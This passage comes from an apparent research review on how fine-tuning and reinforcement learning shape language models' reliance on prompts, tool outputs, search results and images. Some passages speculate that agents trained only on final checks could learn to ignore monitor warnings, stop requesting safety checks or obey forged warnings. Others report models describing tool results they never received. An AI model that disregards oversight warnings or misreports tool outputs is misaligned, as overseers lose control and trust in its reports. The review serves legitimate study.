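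The proof covers only two steps, and only for a suitable step size. In the simplified case, very small steps would bring attention to 93% and leave it there, so it would fall only if a step overshot. A lasting decline would require the balance point to shift, which memorising the context-critical answers would cause. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the real models' reliance on the context often peaked before they had seen any example twice. Llama 2 7B's average attention to the context did rise and fall during training, but Goyal, Baek and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in its answers. The filtering experiment is better evidence for their explanation than the proof is.

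The early rise agrees with the linear theory of Zhang and colleagues, in which a network learns a second input quickly if the first leaves large errors that the second can reduce. The later fall suggests that a language model can learn to use a channel and then partly stop using it. This does not happen in the linear theory, where a network that has learned an input keeps using it as far as it is useful.

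### Remedies with side effects

Removing redundant examples isn't always practical, because many instruction datasets don't separate the supplied text from the request. Goyal, Baek and colleagues therefore tried adding *counterfactual examples*, in which the supplied text contradicts common knowledge and the text's answer counts as correct. When they added examples equal to 10% of the original data to Alpaca, the model more often followed the altered biographies, which closely resemble the added examples. It did not improve on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. With TULU, the added data came to only 1%, and SQuAD accuracy didn't change, but the decline hardly slowed. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) accepts their explanation and uses counterfactual data to train models for retrieval.

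They also tried training only the *query and key matrices*, the weights that determine where attention goes, to limit how many new facts the model could store. This raised reliance on the prompt for the invented events but not for the biographies or sayings, and could lower benchmark scores.

Training only on tasks that depend on supplied text can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), such training made the chatbot Vicuna-7B more faithful to its sources but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The drop also appeared among answers of similar length, so shorter answers don't fully explain it.

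### Text marked as the user's

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, tested whether models could retrieve a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park from a long stretch of unrelated text. A model can't answer this from memory and has no reason to distrust the sentence, so errors here are harder to defend than errors on tests where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

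They compared eight open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters with the same models before instruction tuning. Most of the tuned models made more errors, but the errors largely depended on the *chat template*, the markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Without the markers, the tuned models did much better, and some beat their untuned versions. The tuned models could still find the sentence, but they used this ability less when the template marked the text as the user's.

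The differences were often small. Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that adding the markers shifted attention from the user's text towards the assistant's in every model. They measured this only in the attention head that attended most to the user's text without the markers, so some of the shift may come from how they chose the head. Artificially raising attention to the user's text brought Llama 2 13B Chat to 93.8%, but slightly lowered accuracy on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic.

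Like Goyal, Baek and colleagues, they suspect that the problem comes from training examples the model can answer without the supplied text. They mark the other examples instead of removing these. To choose which to mark, they measure the share of a small instruction-tuned model's attention that goes to the user's text while it produces each response in the training data. If the average exceeds 60%, they add a special token to the request. Only 10% to 23% of the requests in three common datasets exceeded this threshold. After training, a user can add the same token to a request to tell the model to rely on the supplied text.

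They tried this with three models and three datasets. Scores on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Recall of the hidden sentence rose most, from 34% to 70%, when they trained Llama 2 7B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. But GPT-4's rating of that model's general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. This rating also fell in two other combinations and rose in the remaining six. The model may learn other habits from the examples that the token marks, which is more likely when there are few such examples.

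For tools and oversight, the role markers may matter more than the remedy. Software often labels a tool's output or a monitor's message with its own role, and models see few such labels before fine-tuning. If the text under a label was seldom needed in training, a model could learn to give less weight to everything under that label. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested only the user and assistant roles, so this remains a conjecture.

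### The same requests with and without passages

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models on 29,000 requests, one with relevant passages and one without. They then tested both versions with passages in the prompt.

| Model | Average over 11 datasets, trained without passages | Average, trained with passages | Conflict test, trained without passages | Conflict test, trained with passages |
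|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The team trained only small added matrices in the Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which gained 19 and 18 points on the conflict test. When the prompt contained no passages, the versions trained with passages did worse than the other versions. To find out why, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with false facts. The version trained without passages memorized more of the false facts and forgot more of the true ones. When passages supplied the facts, the model stored fewer of them in its weights.

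These gains depended on which words the loss counted. Trained with passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.1% on the conflict test if the loss counted only the response. If the loss also counted the passage, the model scored 33.6%, below the 60.7% it reached when trained without passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has to predict the passage stores its content instead of learning to consult it. If they are right, engineers who train agents on transcripts should exclude tool outputs and warnings from the loss.

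Training with supplied text also improved the models' use of images. The team attached the same image encoder to both versions of each model and trained them identically on images. The versions first trained with passages described pictures more accurately, scoring 18.1 points higher on average on a test that heavily penalised invented details. So training on one channel can improve the use of another, at least when both supply facts the answer needs.

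Lee and colleagues state that earlier studies that found a loss of context awareness had trained on data without external knowledge. But Goyal, Baek and colleagues found this loss even when every training example came with a passage. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues compare finished models. A model trained with passages can end up relying on them more than one trained without them, even if its own reliance was higher halfway through training.

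In a single model, an even mix of requests with and without passages gave the best balance between the two abilities. Sending each request to one of two specialised models, depending on whether it came with a passage, scored slightly higher on average (56.7 against 55.6).

### When passages teach dependence

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of context-parametric inversion. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight short statements. In one condition all eight supported the correct answer, and in another all eight came from a different subject. The researchers then tested the models without statements, with supporting statements, and with statements written to suggest a wrong answer.

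| Model | Statements in training | Accuracy with no statements | Accuracy with supporting statements | Accuracy with misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | not fine-tuned | 23.4% | 60.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | irrelevant | 28.6% | 47.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | relevant | 23.2% | 73.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | not fine-tuned | 63.5% | 85.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | irrelevant | 64.7% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
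| Qwen3 14B | relevant | 58.4% | 89.8% | 28.5% |

Training with relevant statements made the models better at using good information, more easily misled by bad information, and worse when given no statements. The three model sizes in between showed the same pattern. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this "context addiction". It is a case of over-trust, since the larger model was right about twice as often without statements as with misleading ones.

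When the team added eight irrelevant statements to the test questions, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on relevant statements scored 58.2%, about the same as with no statements, so the models hadn't merely become used to seeing eight statements. In three of the smaller models, the team trained either the attention weights alone or the feed-forward layers alone, which researchers associate with stored facts. The models with trained attention did better with supporting statements and 6 to 12 points worse with misleading ones. This supports the idea behind Goyal, Baek and colleagues' theory that changes in attention control how much a model relies on its prompt, although here the changes increased that reliance.

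In a separate experiment, small networks learned simple rules from scratch, with worked examples in the prompt. More worked examples made the networks more dependent on them for operations on binary strings and on letters, but generally not for digit arithmetic or a substitution cipher. Gradients during training shrank only in the binary-string and letter tasks. Uzunoglu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the worked examples had made those tasks easier to learn.

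### What the text added to each example

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from a difference in how much the supplied text helped during training. It helped little in the examples that Goyal, Baek and colleagues filtered out, because the model could already produce the response without it. In the Qwen3 study, supporting statements raised accuracy before any fine-tuning by 22 points in the largest model and 37 in the smallest. Uzunoglu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, write these statements to support the correct answer, so following them in training was nearly always right. In both studies, training favoured whichever source most easily lowered the loss, the supplied text or what the model already knew.

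These results don't rule out Goyal, Baek and colleagues' account. The largest Qwen3 model could answer almost two thirds of the questions unaided, and on that account those questions should have shifted its attention back to stored knowledge. This may have happened, since Uzunoglu and colleagues don't report how reliance on the prompt changed during training, and it could have peaked and then partly declined. After all, Llama 2 7B also ended its training slightly more reliant on the prompt than it began. It may also matter that reading eight short statements which point to the answer is easier than recalling it.

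Neither team trained models on warnings, but the same reasoning suggests two risks. If most warnings only repeat what is already in an agent's own transcript, training could make the agent use them less, even after it has learned to heed them. If warnings are always needed and correct, training doesn't teach the agent when to doubt one, so it might abandon a harmless task after a false alarm or obey a forged warning.

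Relying more on supplied text does not always improve performance. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge do little harm on tasks that need hardly any knowledge, but considerable harm on tasks that need a lot. Repeating the supplied text, which makes models rely on it more, helped in some cases but hurt when the model should have used its stored knowledge instead.

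The models in these studies are small, and many are old. The rise and fall appeared in 2023 models of about 7 billion parameters. Wang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues up to 32 billion, and Uzunoglu and colleagues up to 14 billion. All four teams used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written responses, whereas developers of current agents also rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

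Later tests suggest that models now rarely ignore a single clear passage outright. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a passage contradicted what the models knew, four of five followed the passage at least 94% of the time, however certain they were of the fact. *Rewired or Gated?* found that instruction tuning made models more likely to reject a false claim when it was short and unsupported. When a coherent passage presented a false claim as evidence, models followed it 88% to 100% of the time, both before and after tuning.

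## Experiments on reinforcement learning with tools

In supervised fine-tuning, the written responses show a model where to use a tool, but in reinforcement learning the model has to try the tool itself. This means a model can also lose a channel by no longer calling the tool, because it then gets no output to read.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The model writes its reasoning as text and puts any code between two markers. When it writes the closing marker, the software pauses the model, runs the code, inserts the output or error message into the text, and lets the model continue. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of whether or how the model used code.

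In one common training method, *group relative policy optimization*, the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the rewards. Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in an above-average attempt and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in a below-average one. ReTool used an older method that can instead compare an attempt's reward with a learned estimate, but it adjusts token probabilities on the same principle.

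Engineers usually leave the inserted tokens out of this update because the model did not write them. The model still reads them, but training doesn't teach it to produce them. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a search engine. The model's average score on seven sets of factual questions was 43.1% when the retrieved text was left out of the update and 34.3% when it was included. Lee and colleagues found a similar difference in supervised fine-tuning. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also describes leaving retrieved text out of the update.

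### How a useful tool can lose

Under such a reward, training reinforces a tool call only if attempts that include it score higher on average than attempts that don't. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems without a tool and 75% with it, but would solve 95% with the tool after practice. If it makes 20 attempts each way, 15 are correct with the tool and 16 without. Scoring correct answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0 gives an average of 0.775, so each correct attempt is 0.225 above the average and each wrong one is 0.775 below. These differences add up to −0.5 for the attempts with the tool and +0.5 for those without. Training therefore makes tool calls less likely, even though three quarters of the attempts that used the tool were correct.

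The model might still improve with the tool before it stops using it. Let p be the share of attempts with a call and q the accuracy of those attempts. A simplified model of the race, with invented numbers, is

change in the log-odds of p = a × p(1 − p)(q − 0.80)

change in q = b × p × (0.95 − q)

The log-odds of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant a sets how fast reward changes the habit of calling, and b sets how fast practice improves the skill. If p starts at 50%, q starts at 75% and a is 100 times b, calls fall to 41% of attempts, then rise once using the tool works as well as unaided reasoning. If a is instead 1,000 times b, calls fall to 0.3%. The equations still predict an eventual recovery, because a little practice continues. But with eight attempts per question, only about one question in 44 would have any calls, and the rest would provide no comparison between calling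 and not calling.

Easy questions make this worse. If the model always answers a question correctly without the tool, calling the tool can't raise its score, but can lower it if something goes wrong. Adding such questions gives the model practice with the tool but no reason to keep using it.

### Image operations that a model abandoned

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, observed this trap in a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images. They gave it two new operations, enlarging part of an image and selecting frames from a video. With only a description of the operations in its prompt, the model used them in 20.2% of its training attempts, and 40.6% of those attempts produced an execution error. It answered correctly in 23.2% of the attempts that used an operation and in 49.5% of the others. During reinforcement learning, its use of the operations fell to zero.

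Fine-tuning the model on worked examples first did not prevent the decline. Su and colleagues used 7,500 examples, of which 5,500 used the operations. The fine-tuned model used the operations in about 55% of attempts, but ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that to zero within 240 steps. The researchers attribute this to the model's weaker skill with the operations and to the many training questions it could answer without them.

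Their remedy is a "curiosity" bonus for attempts that use an operation when few other attempts at the same question do:

bonus = 0.5 × max(0.3 − share of attempts that use an operation, 0)

If one attempt in eight uses an operation, that attempt earns a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or about 0.09, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The bonus disappears once three of the eight use one. Each operation after the first in an attempt incurs a penalty of 0.05, to discourage needless ones.

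With this reward, use of the operations fell for about 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80% of training attempts. The bonus kept the model using the operations until they raised its reward even without the bonus. But the bonus is too small to work in every case. For the model without the warm start, a bonus of 0.09 could not have offset a 26-percentage-point gap in accuracy.

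| Version | V* (fine detail) | TallyQA (counting) | MVBench (video) | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Warm start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 |
| Warm start, then training without the bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| Warm start, then training with the bonus | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

The model that stopped using the operations ended only about 2.5 points behind on average, and it still matched or beat the original model on every test. It can therefore be hard to tell from benchmark scores that a model has stopped using the operations, because it keeps improving by other means.

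### Runs in which tool use rose

In several other projects, a reward for correct answers was enough to increase tool use. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) used no worked examples of tool use to train models that already specialised in mathematics. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and a growing share of the code ran without errors. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, about 14 percentage points more than with the same kind of training without a code interpreter.

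ReTool used supervised training before reinforcement learning. By the end of reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of the model's responses contained code. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 67.0% on the same competition after 400 training steps, while a version trained to reason only in text scored 40.0% after 1,080. In Search-R1, the model searched more often as training went on.

Tool use sometimes falls before it rises, as in the faster version of the race above. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes this dip in general-purpose models that learned to write code for mathematics without worked examples. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually used code in 89% of its responses. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allowed at most two calls per problem, ended up making about 0.07 calls per response. It averaged 10.3% on seven tests, compared with 10.6% for a version without the tool. When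 allowed four calls, the same kind of model made about two per response and scored 16.3%. The failed run is consistent with the trap, but a single run could also fail by chance.

Engineers still add rewards for tool use when a model starts without the skill. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model did not reliably use a new Python tool for programming contests. The researchers used extra rewards to teach it to call the tool, then collected its attempts and fine-tuned the original model on them. They did the same for a second tool, which tests whether a program is too slow, and then ran a final round of training that scored the solutions.

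### Starting skill, difficulty and cost

The model's initial skill with the tool explains much of the difference between these runs, but not all of it. The scores below come from different tests, so they can be compared only within each row.

| Training run | Score with the tool before reinforcement learning | Score without it | Tool use during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner, no warm start | 23.2% | 49.5% | fell from 20% to zero |
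| Search-R1, 7B | 20.6% | 18.1% | rose |
| ReTool, 32B | 40.9% | 26.7% | rose to 98% |
| SimpleTIR, 7B | 18.0% | 51.9% | rose, then levelled off |

The ReTool model's score with the tool comes from after its warm start, while its score without the tool comes from before. For Search-R1, the 20.6% is the score of an untrained model prompted to write its own searches. The untrained model scored 30.4% when software instead fetched passages for every question. The search results were clearly useful, and much of what the model lacked was skill at requesting them.

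The last row, *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), doesn't fit this pattern. Its general-purpose model at first did far worse on a standard mathematics test with an interpreter than without one, but after training it scored 88.4% with the interpreter. It probably learned to use the tool partly because it had received no instruction tuning, so its reasoning in text was undeveloped too. Pixel Reasoner's model, by contrast, had a well-practised alternative to its tools. On AIME 2024, SimpleTIR's model began at 1.7% with the tool and 3.2% without, so on hard problems the difference in reward was too small to push it away from the tool much. Models may also learn quickly to write code in the expected format.

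Xue and colleagues also had to change the training. Ordinary reinforcement learning became unstable when the model could call the interpreter several times in one attempt, and the model's best score on the test was 73.1%. They trace this to the interpreter's output, which differs from the text the model learned from. After reading it, the model writes increasingly improbable tokens, which can cause very large updates, and later turns may degenerate into nonsense. The whole attempt then gets a low reward, so training also penalises the sensible calls at its beginning and pushes the model back towards single-turn answers. Excluding the interpreter's output from the update doesn't prevent this, because the problem arises in the tokens the model writes afterwards.

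They solve this by discarding any attempt with a "void turn", which contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. This removes many failed tool attempts from the comparison. In the earlier example, if two of the five failures with the tool had void turns and were dropped, 15 of the remaining 18 attempts would be correct, or 83%. This is higher than the 80% without the tool, so training would now favour calling the tool. Filtering out individual improbable tokens did not work nearly as well. Stopping an attempt at a void turn but still penalising it gave 77.3%, so most of the benefit came from not counting these attempts.

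Question difficulty matters because a tool can improve accuracy only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. Search-R1 trained on factual questions, most of which the model could not answer from memory. ToRL's team selected 28,740 competition problems for a balanced range of difficulty. *Agent RL Scaling Law* describes filtering out questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% or fewer than 20% of attempts. These choices resemble the advice from supervised fine-tuning to remove examples that the model can answer without the supplied text.

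Tool calls can also slow training. In these runs the delay mostly affected the engineers, since the reward did not penalize the time a call takes. A training step in ToRL took 118 seconds without the tool, 237 with one call allowed and 288 with two. The team therefore allowed only one call by default, although allowing a second raised average accuracy by about 2 points. If the reward did include a penalty for each call, training would reinforce tool use only when it improved accuracy by enough to outweigh the penalty.

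Li, Zou and Liu tried a related penalty, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for any response whose code failed to run. Since the rewards for correct and wrong answers differ by 2, this lowers the reward as much as a drop of 25 percentage points in accuracy would. The penalty did not improve the results. They suspect that it encourages very simple code, which rarely fails to run but doesn't solve the problem.

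### Calling a tool without using its result

A model can call tools more often without using the results in its answers. Su and colleagues trained one version of Pixel Reasoner whose warm start contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. At first it used the image operations more often, but their failure rate also rose. It often received an error message, reasoned from the original picture anyway, and still answered correctly, so it received both the bonus for the call and the reward for the answer. This version scored lower on all four tests than the version that had abandoned the operations.

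In one example of this failure from Su and colleagues, the operation returned only an error, but the model still described what the selected frames showed. Training data can teach the same habit. When the researchers had GPT-4o write worked examples, some contained a failed operation followed by a correct answer from text reasoning alone. They switched to a fixed template so that their own model would not imitate these examples.

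ToRL's training curves offer slightly better evidence of use. Li, Zou and Liu found that the share of code written before the final answer rose during training, and only that code can affect the answer. They also show a response in which the model solved a problem in text, saw that the interpreter's output contradicted its answer, and corrected itself. Xue and colleagues used another model to look for such patterns in correct responses and found error correction in 38.0% of SimpleTIR's and 25.8% of ReTool's. These observations make it likely that the models used many of the results. Running a conflict test at intervals during training would show whether trust in the tool grows with the number of calls.

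Rewarding the final answer can teach a model when to believe a tool's result, but only through calls where the tool and the model's own reasoning disagree. Suppose that in 100 calls, both are right 75 times, both are wrong 10 times, only the tool is right 10 times, and only the model's reasoning is right 5 times. The model's choice of which to trust affects its reward only in the 15 calls where one is right and the other is wrong, and the tool is right in 10 of those. Such cases become rarer as the model improves.

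Results from trained models support the distinction between calling a tool and believing its output. Xu and colleagues attribute at least 15% of the errors of each tool-trained model they studied to ignoring a correct tool result. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) found that Search-R1 still answers when the search tool refuses, possibly because its training never rewarded admitting ignorance.

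A model normally receives a monitor's warnings without requesting them, so it can't cut them off by no longer asking. But it can still learn to disregard them. Suppose an agent passes the final check in 90% of attempts where it ignores a warning and takes a shortcut, and in 70% of attempts where it complies. A reward based only on that check will train it to ignore the warning. In the tool example, more practice could eventually make the tool worth using, but here it may only make the shortcut more reliable. If the agent has to request an optional safety check, it could learn both to stop requesting the check and to ignore the result.

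### Rewarding answers that depend on the input

Training can also reward a model directly for using an input that is always present. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first examined 200 errors made by a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions about images. They classified 67% as misreadings of the image. A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model read the image properly or guessed well from the question.

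Their method turns an ablation test into part of the training objective. After the model writes a response, they compute how probable that response is with the full image and again with, typically, 60% of the image's patches blacked out. If r is the ratio of these two probabilities, the added term is

r − log r − 1

The term is zero if masking the image doesn't change the response's probability, and about 0.31 if the response is twice as probable with the full image. Training increases this term along with the usual reward, but gives it a small weight, such as 0.01 or 0.02.

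The method raised average accuracy in all five comparisons, which used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In four of them, the gain was between 2.0 and 2.9 points. In the fifth it was 8.2 points, but the ordinary training run had collapsed in its later stages, which exaggerates the new method's advantage. Improvements were larger on questions that depend heavily on the image. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at counting objects rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, while its score on one of the general mathematics tests fell slightly. In a second manual check, errors from misreading the image were 30.5% less common.

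Too much of this reward harms accuracy. When Wang, Guo and colleagues doubled its weight from 0.02 to 0.04, a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, below the 47.9% it reached with ordinary training. Models that collapsed like this inserted unrelated words into their reasoning, because the added term rewards any text whose probability depends on the image, whether or not it helps answer the question. The team reduced the problem by also penalising randomness in the model's output, both when the image was masked and when it wasn't, but this did not prevent the collapse in the run with the highest weight. Blacking out the whole image worked less well than masking part of it. They attribute this to the model learning to attend to the image whatever it contains.

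They also checked whether the trained models were too dependent on images by adding pictures of pure noise to text-only questions. The models did about as well as models trained the usual way, or better. Noise is easy to dismiss, so a misleading picture would have been a harder test. A similar term for warnings would reward an agent for acting differently whenever a warning is present, so the rest of the reward would have to penalise it for obeying false alarms.

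## Observations of how trained agents treat tool outputs and retrieved evidence

Most studies of agents test a finished model and record what it does with the results it receives. These studies can show that the model neglects results during use, but not that training taught it to do so. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after training, or after training on different data, and few studies of agents do this. The difference matters in practice because a better prompt or a rule in the surrounding software may be enough to fix neglect during use, whereas neglect learned in training may need different training data.

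### Correct results that models overrode

Xu and colleagues, who named the "Tool Ignored" pattern, studied models that had learned to use a Python interpreter through reinforcement learning, including those from ToRL, ReTool and SimpleTIR. They had a language model check more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between the written reasoning and the interpreter's output. Such contradictions appeared in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, and in over half of these cases the studied model kept its own conclusion. They also found that, for each of four models on each of four problem sets, the interpreter had returned a correct result in at least 15% of the wrong answers.

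This count covers only errors, so it leaves out the cases where the model's choice turned out well. Even a model with good judgement about its tool would make some errors of this kind. The language model that did the counting checked only whether the interpreter's output was correct, so the count may also include mistakes in copying a result into the final answer.

The remedy uses the model's confidence in its own program to decide whether the model should trust the result. When the output arrives, the software pauses the model, takes the highest probability the model gave to any token at each position in the program, and computes the geometric mean. If the mean is above 0.96, the software inserts a sentence, written as if it were the model's own thought, saying that it should believe the result. If the mean is below 0.96, it inserts one saying that the model should consider improving the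 code or changing its reasoning. For example, if the model was certain of 96 tokens in a 100-token program and gave a probability of one half to the other four, the mean is 0.973, which is above the threshold. With six such uncertain tokens, the mean is 0.959, which is below it.

This raised the average accuracy of each of eight models across five benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points. ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. For the four 7-billion-parameter models, one benchmark, Minerva, accounted for between two fifths and two thirds of the total gain, so the typical benefit on other problems is smaller than the average gain.

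The models improved without any retraining, so they could already use many of the results they had overridden. But Xu and colleagues didn't test the models as they were before reinforcement learning. Their audit therefore shows that the trained models neglected results they could have used, but not whether the training made them more or less likely to do so.

### Evidence that agents did not open

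An agent can also neglect evidence by never opening it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) analysed 12,000 runs in which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages. One tool searched and returned short snippets of five passages, and another opened a passage in full. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini often searched, saw the snippets and answered without opening any of the passages.

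Roh and Han's remedy, READ-GATE, works at runtime. If the agent tries to answer before opening a passage, the software rejects the answer and prompts the agent to read one. Each dataset in the table has 1,000 questions, and the last two columns give the change in accuracy over all of them.

| Dataset | Questions answered without opening a passage | Gain on those questions when forced to read | Overall change with READ-GATE | Overall change when the software supplied the text |
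|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 14.9 points | +3.2 | −0.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 19.9 points | +5.3 | −7.4 |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 14.9 points | +9.4 | +3.9 |

Almost all of the overall improvement comes from the skipped questions. On MuSiQue, for example, accuracy rose by 14.9 percentage points on the 617 skipped questions, which adds about 92 correct answers out of 1,000 questions in total.

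The last column shows a control in which the software responded to the same attempts to answer early by simply adding the text of the top-ranked passage to the conversation. This was usually the passage that agents opened when forced to read, yet adding it helped much less and sometimes did harm. In a further test on 500 MuSiQue questions, accuracy rose by 8.2 points with READ-GATE, 5.2 points when the text appeared as the result of a tool call the agent had not made, and 4.4 points when it appeared as a user's message. Roh and Han think agents make better use of text they have chosen to read, but they don't consider this settled. A monitor's warning also arrives unrequested, so an agent might make less use of it than of information it asked for.

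How often a model skips reading depends heavily on its settings. GPT-5-mini skipped reading much less often at its medium reasoning setting, and READ-GATE no longer helped there. With READ-GATE, accuracy stayed the same on HotpotQA and fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue, in samples of 100 questions each. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the forced reads used up steps that the agent needed to finish. But more reasoning does not always lead to more reading. When Roh and Han let Gemini 2.5 Flash think for up to 1,024 tokens, the share of questions it answered without opening a passage rose by 6 to 43 points, depending on the dataset, and it answered fewer questions correctly. The study does not tie this neglect to particular training.

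Software often saves a long tool output to a file instead of placing it in the model's input. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects accuracy, using a chemistry simulator called PHREEQC and 158 multiple-choice questions. The agent either received the simulator's report directly in its input or received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. When given only the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

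The GPT models usually answered from a second file, which they had told the simulator to write and which held the same values with more digits. In one run, the report gave an acidity of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options. When cutting off digits led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

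To separate the effect of how the report was delivered from the effect of simulation quality, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run in two ways, once with the report in its input and once with a table of contents instead. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the table of contents. Instructing the model to round correctly did not help. When the prompt named the report as the file to trust, GPT-5.2 always opened it and was as accurate as it had been with the report in its input.

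The unopened report was nearly redundant because the agent's own file contained the same result. Skipping it did harm mainly because the models rounded badly and the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. The loss would probably be smaller if the options were further apart. One sentence in the prompt removed the problem, which suggests that the models did not have a fixed tendency to ignore the report.

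### Searching on after useless results

Agents sometimes judge a tool's output correctly but don't act on that judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight actions to answer a question with a search tool that could fail by returning a paragraph from an unrelated question. The tool failed throughout some runs and recovered after one to three searches in others, so neither giving up at once nor persisting to the end was right in every run.

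After each tool result, the researchers asked the model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven models stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

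An agent that stops late may be running out of time rather than responding to accumulated failures. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step, after an unbroken run of useless results and after a history that included a useful one. All four open models were less likely to answer after the unbroken run. This could be reasonable, since a useful result gives an agent something to answer with. But in a statistical model that separated the effect of time from that of accumulated failures, further useless results did not make the smaller models more likely to stop.

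Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped but did not make them respond to the failures. If the prompt stated the number of actions allowed, the smaller models tended to answer on the last one. When the limit doubled from eight to sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth action instead and were no more successful when the tool kept failing. Showing them a running count of useless results did not make them stop in response to it either. A software rule that left answering as the only option after five useless results in a row did work, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's average success across the different kinds of failure from 50.1% to 59.8%. Whether the rule helps depends on how soon tools recover, because it can make an agent give up just before a slow tool starts working again.

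This failure resembles cases where a model encodes information but doesn't use it, except that these models state their judgement when asked. Search-R1 also often failed to stop in response to the evidence, using all its actions on 45% of questions when the tool failed throughout. Its training evidently did not teach it when to give up on a tool, but the study did not test whether the training made it worse at this.

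### When the search tool says it has no answer

Most search tools return their best matches even if nothing relevant exists. Chandradevan and colleagues tested what agents do when the tool instead reports that a search failed. They used 557 questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, from which they removed every article that contained the answer. In one condition, the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. In another, it returned a message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. A third condition kept the ordinary tool and told the agent in its prompt to answer "unknown" if it lacked evidence.

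The table averages two sets of questions. Abstaining means answering "unknown" or something equivalent.

| Model | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, prompt instruction | Abstained, tool reported failure | Wrong answers, tool reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 40% |
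| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | 1% | 94% |

For the first three models, the tool's message raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7%. It had almost no effect on the other three, though for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. The message did not forbid this, so some of these answers were sensible. But the two models were wrong slightly more often than right, and they seldom told the user that they didn't know. They responded more to the prompt than to the tool, whereas the first three models did the opposite.

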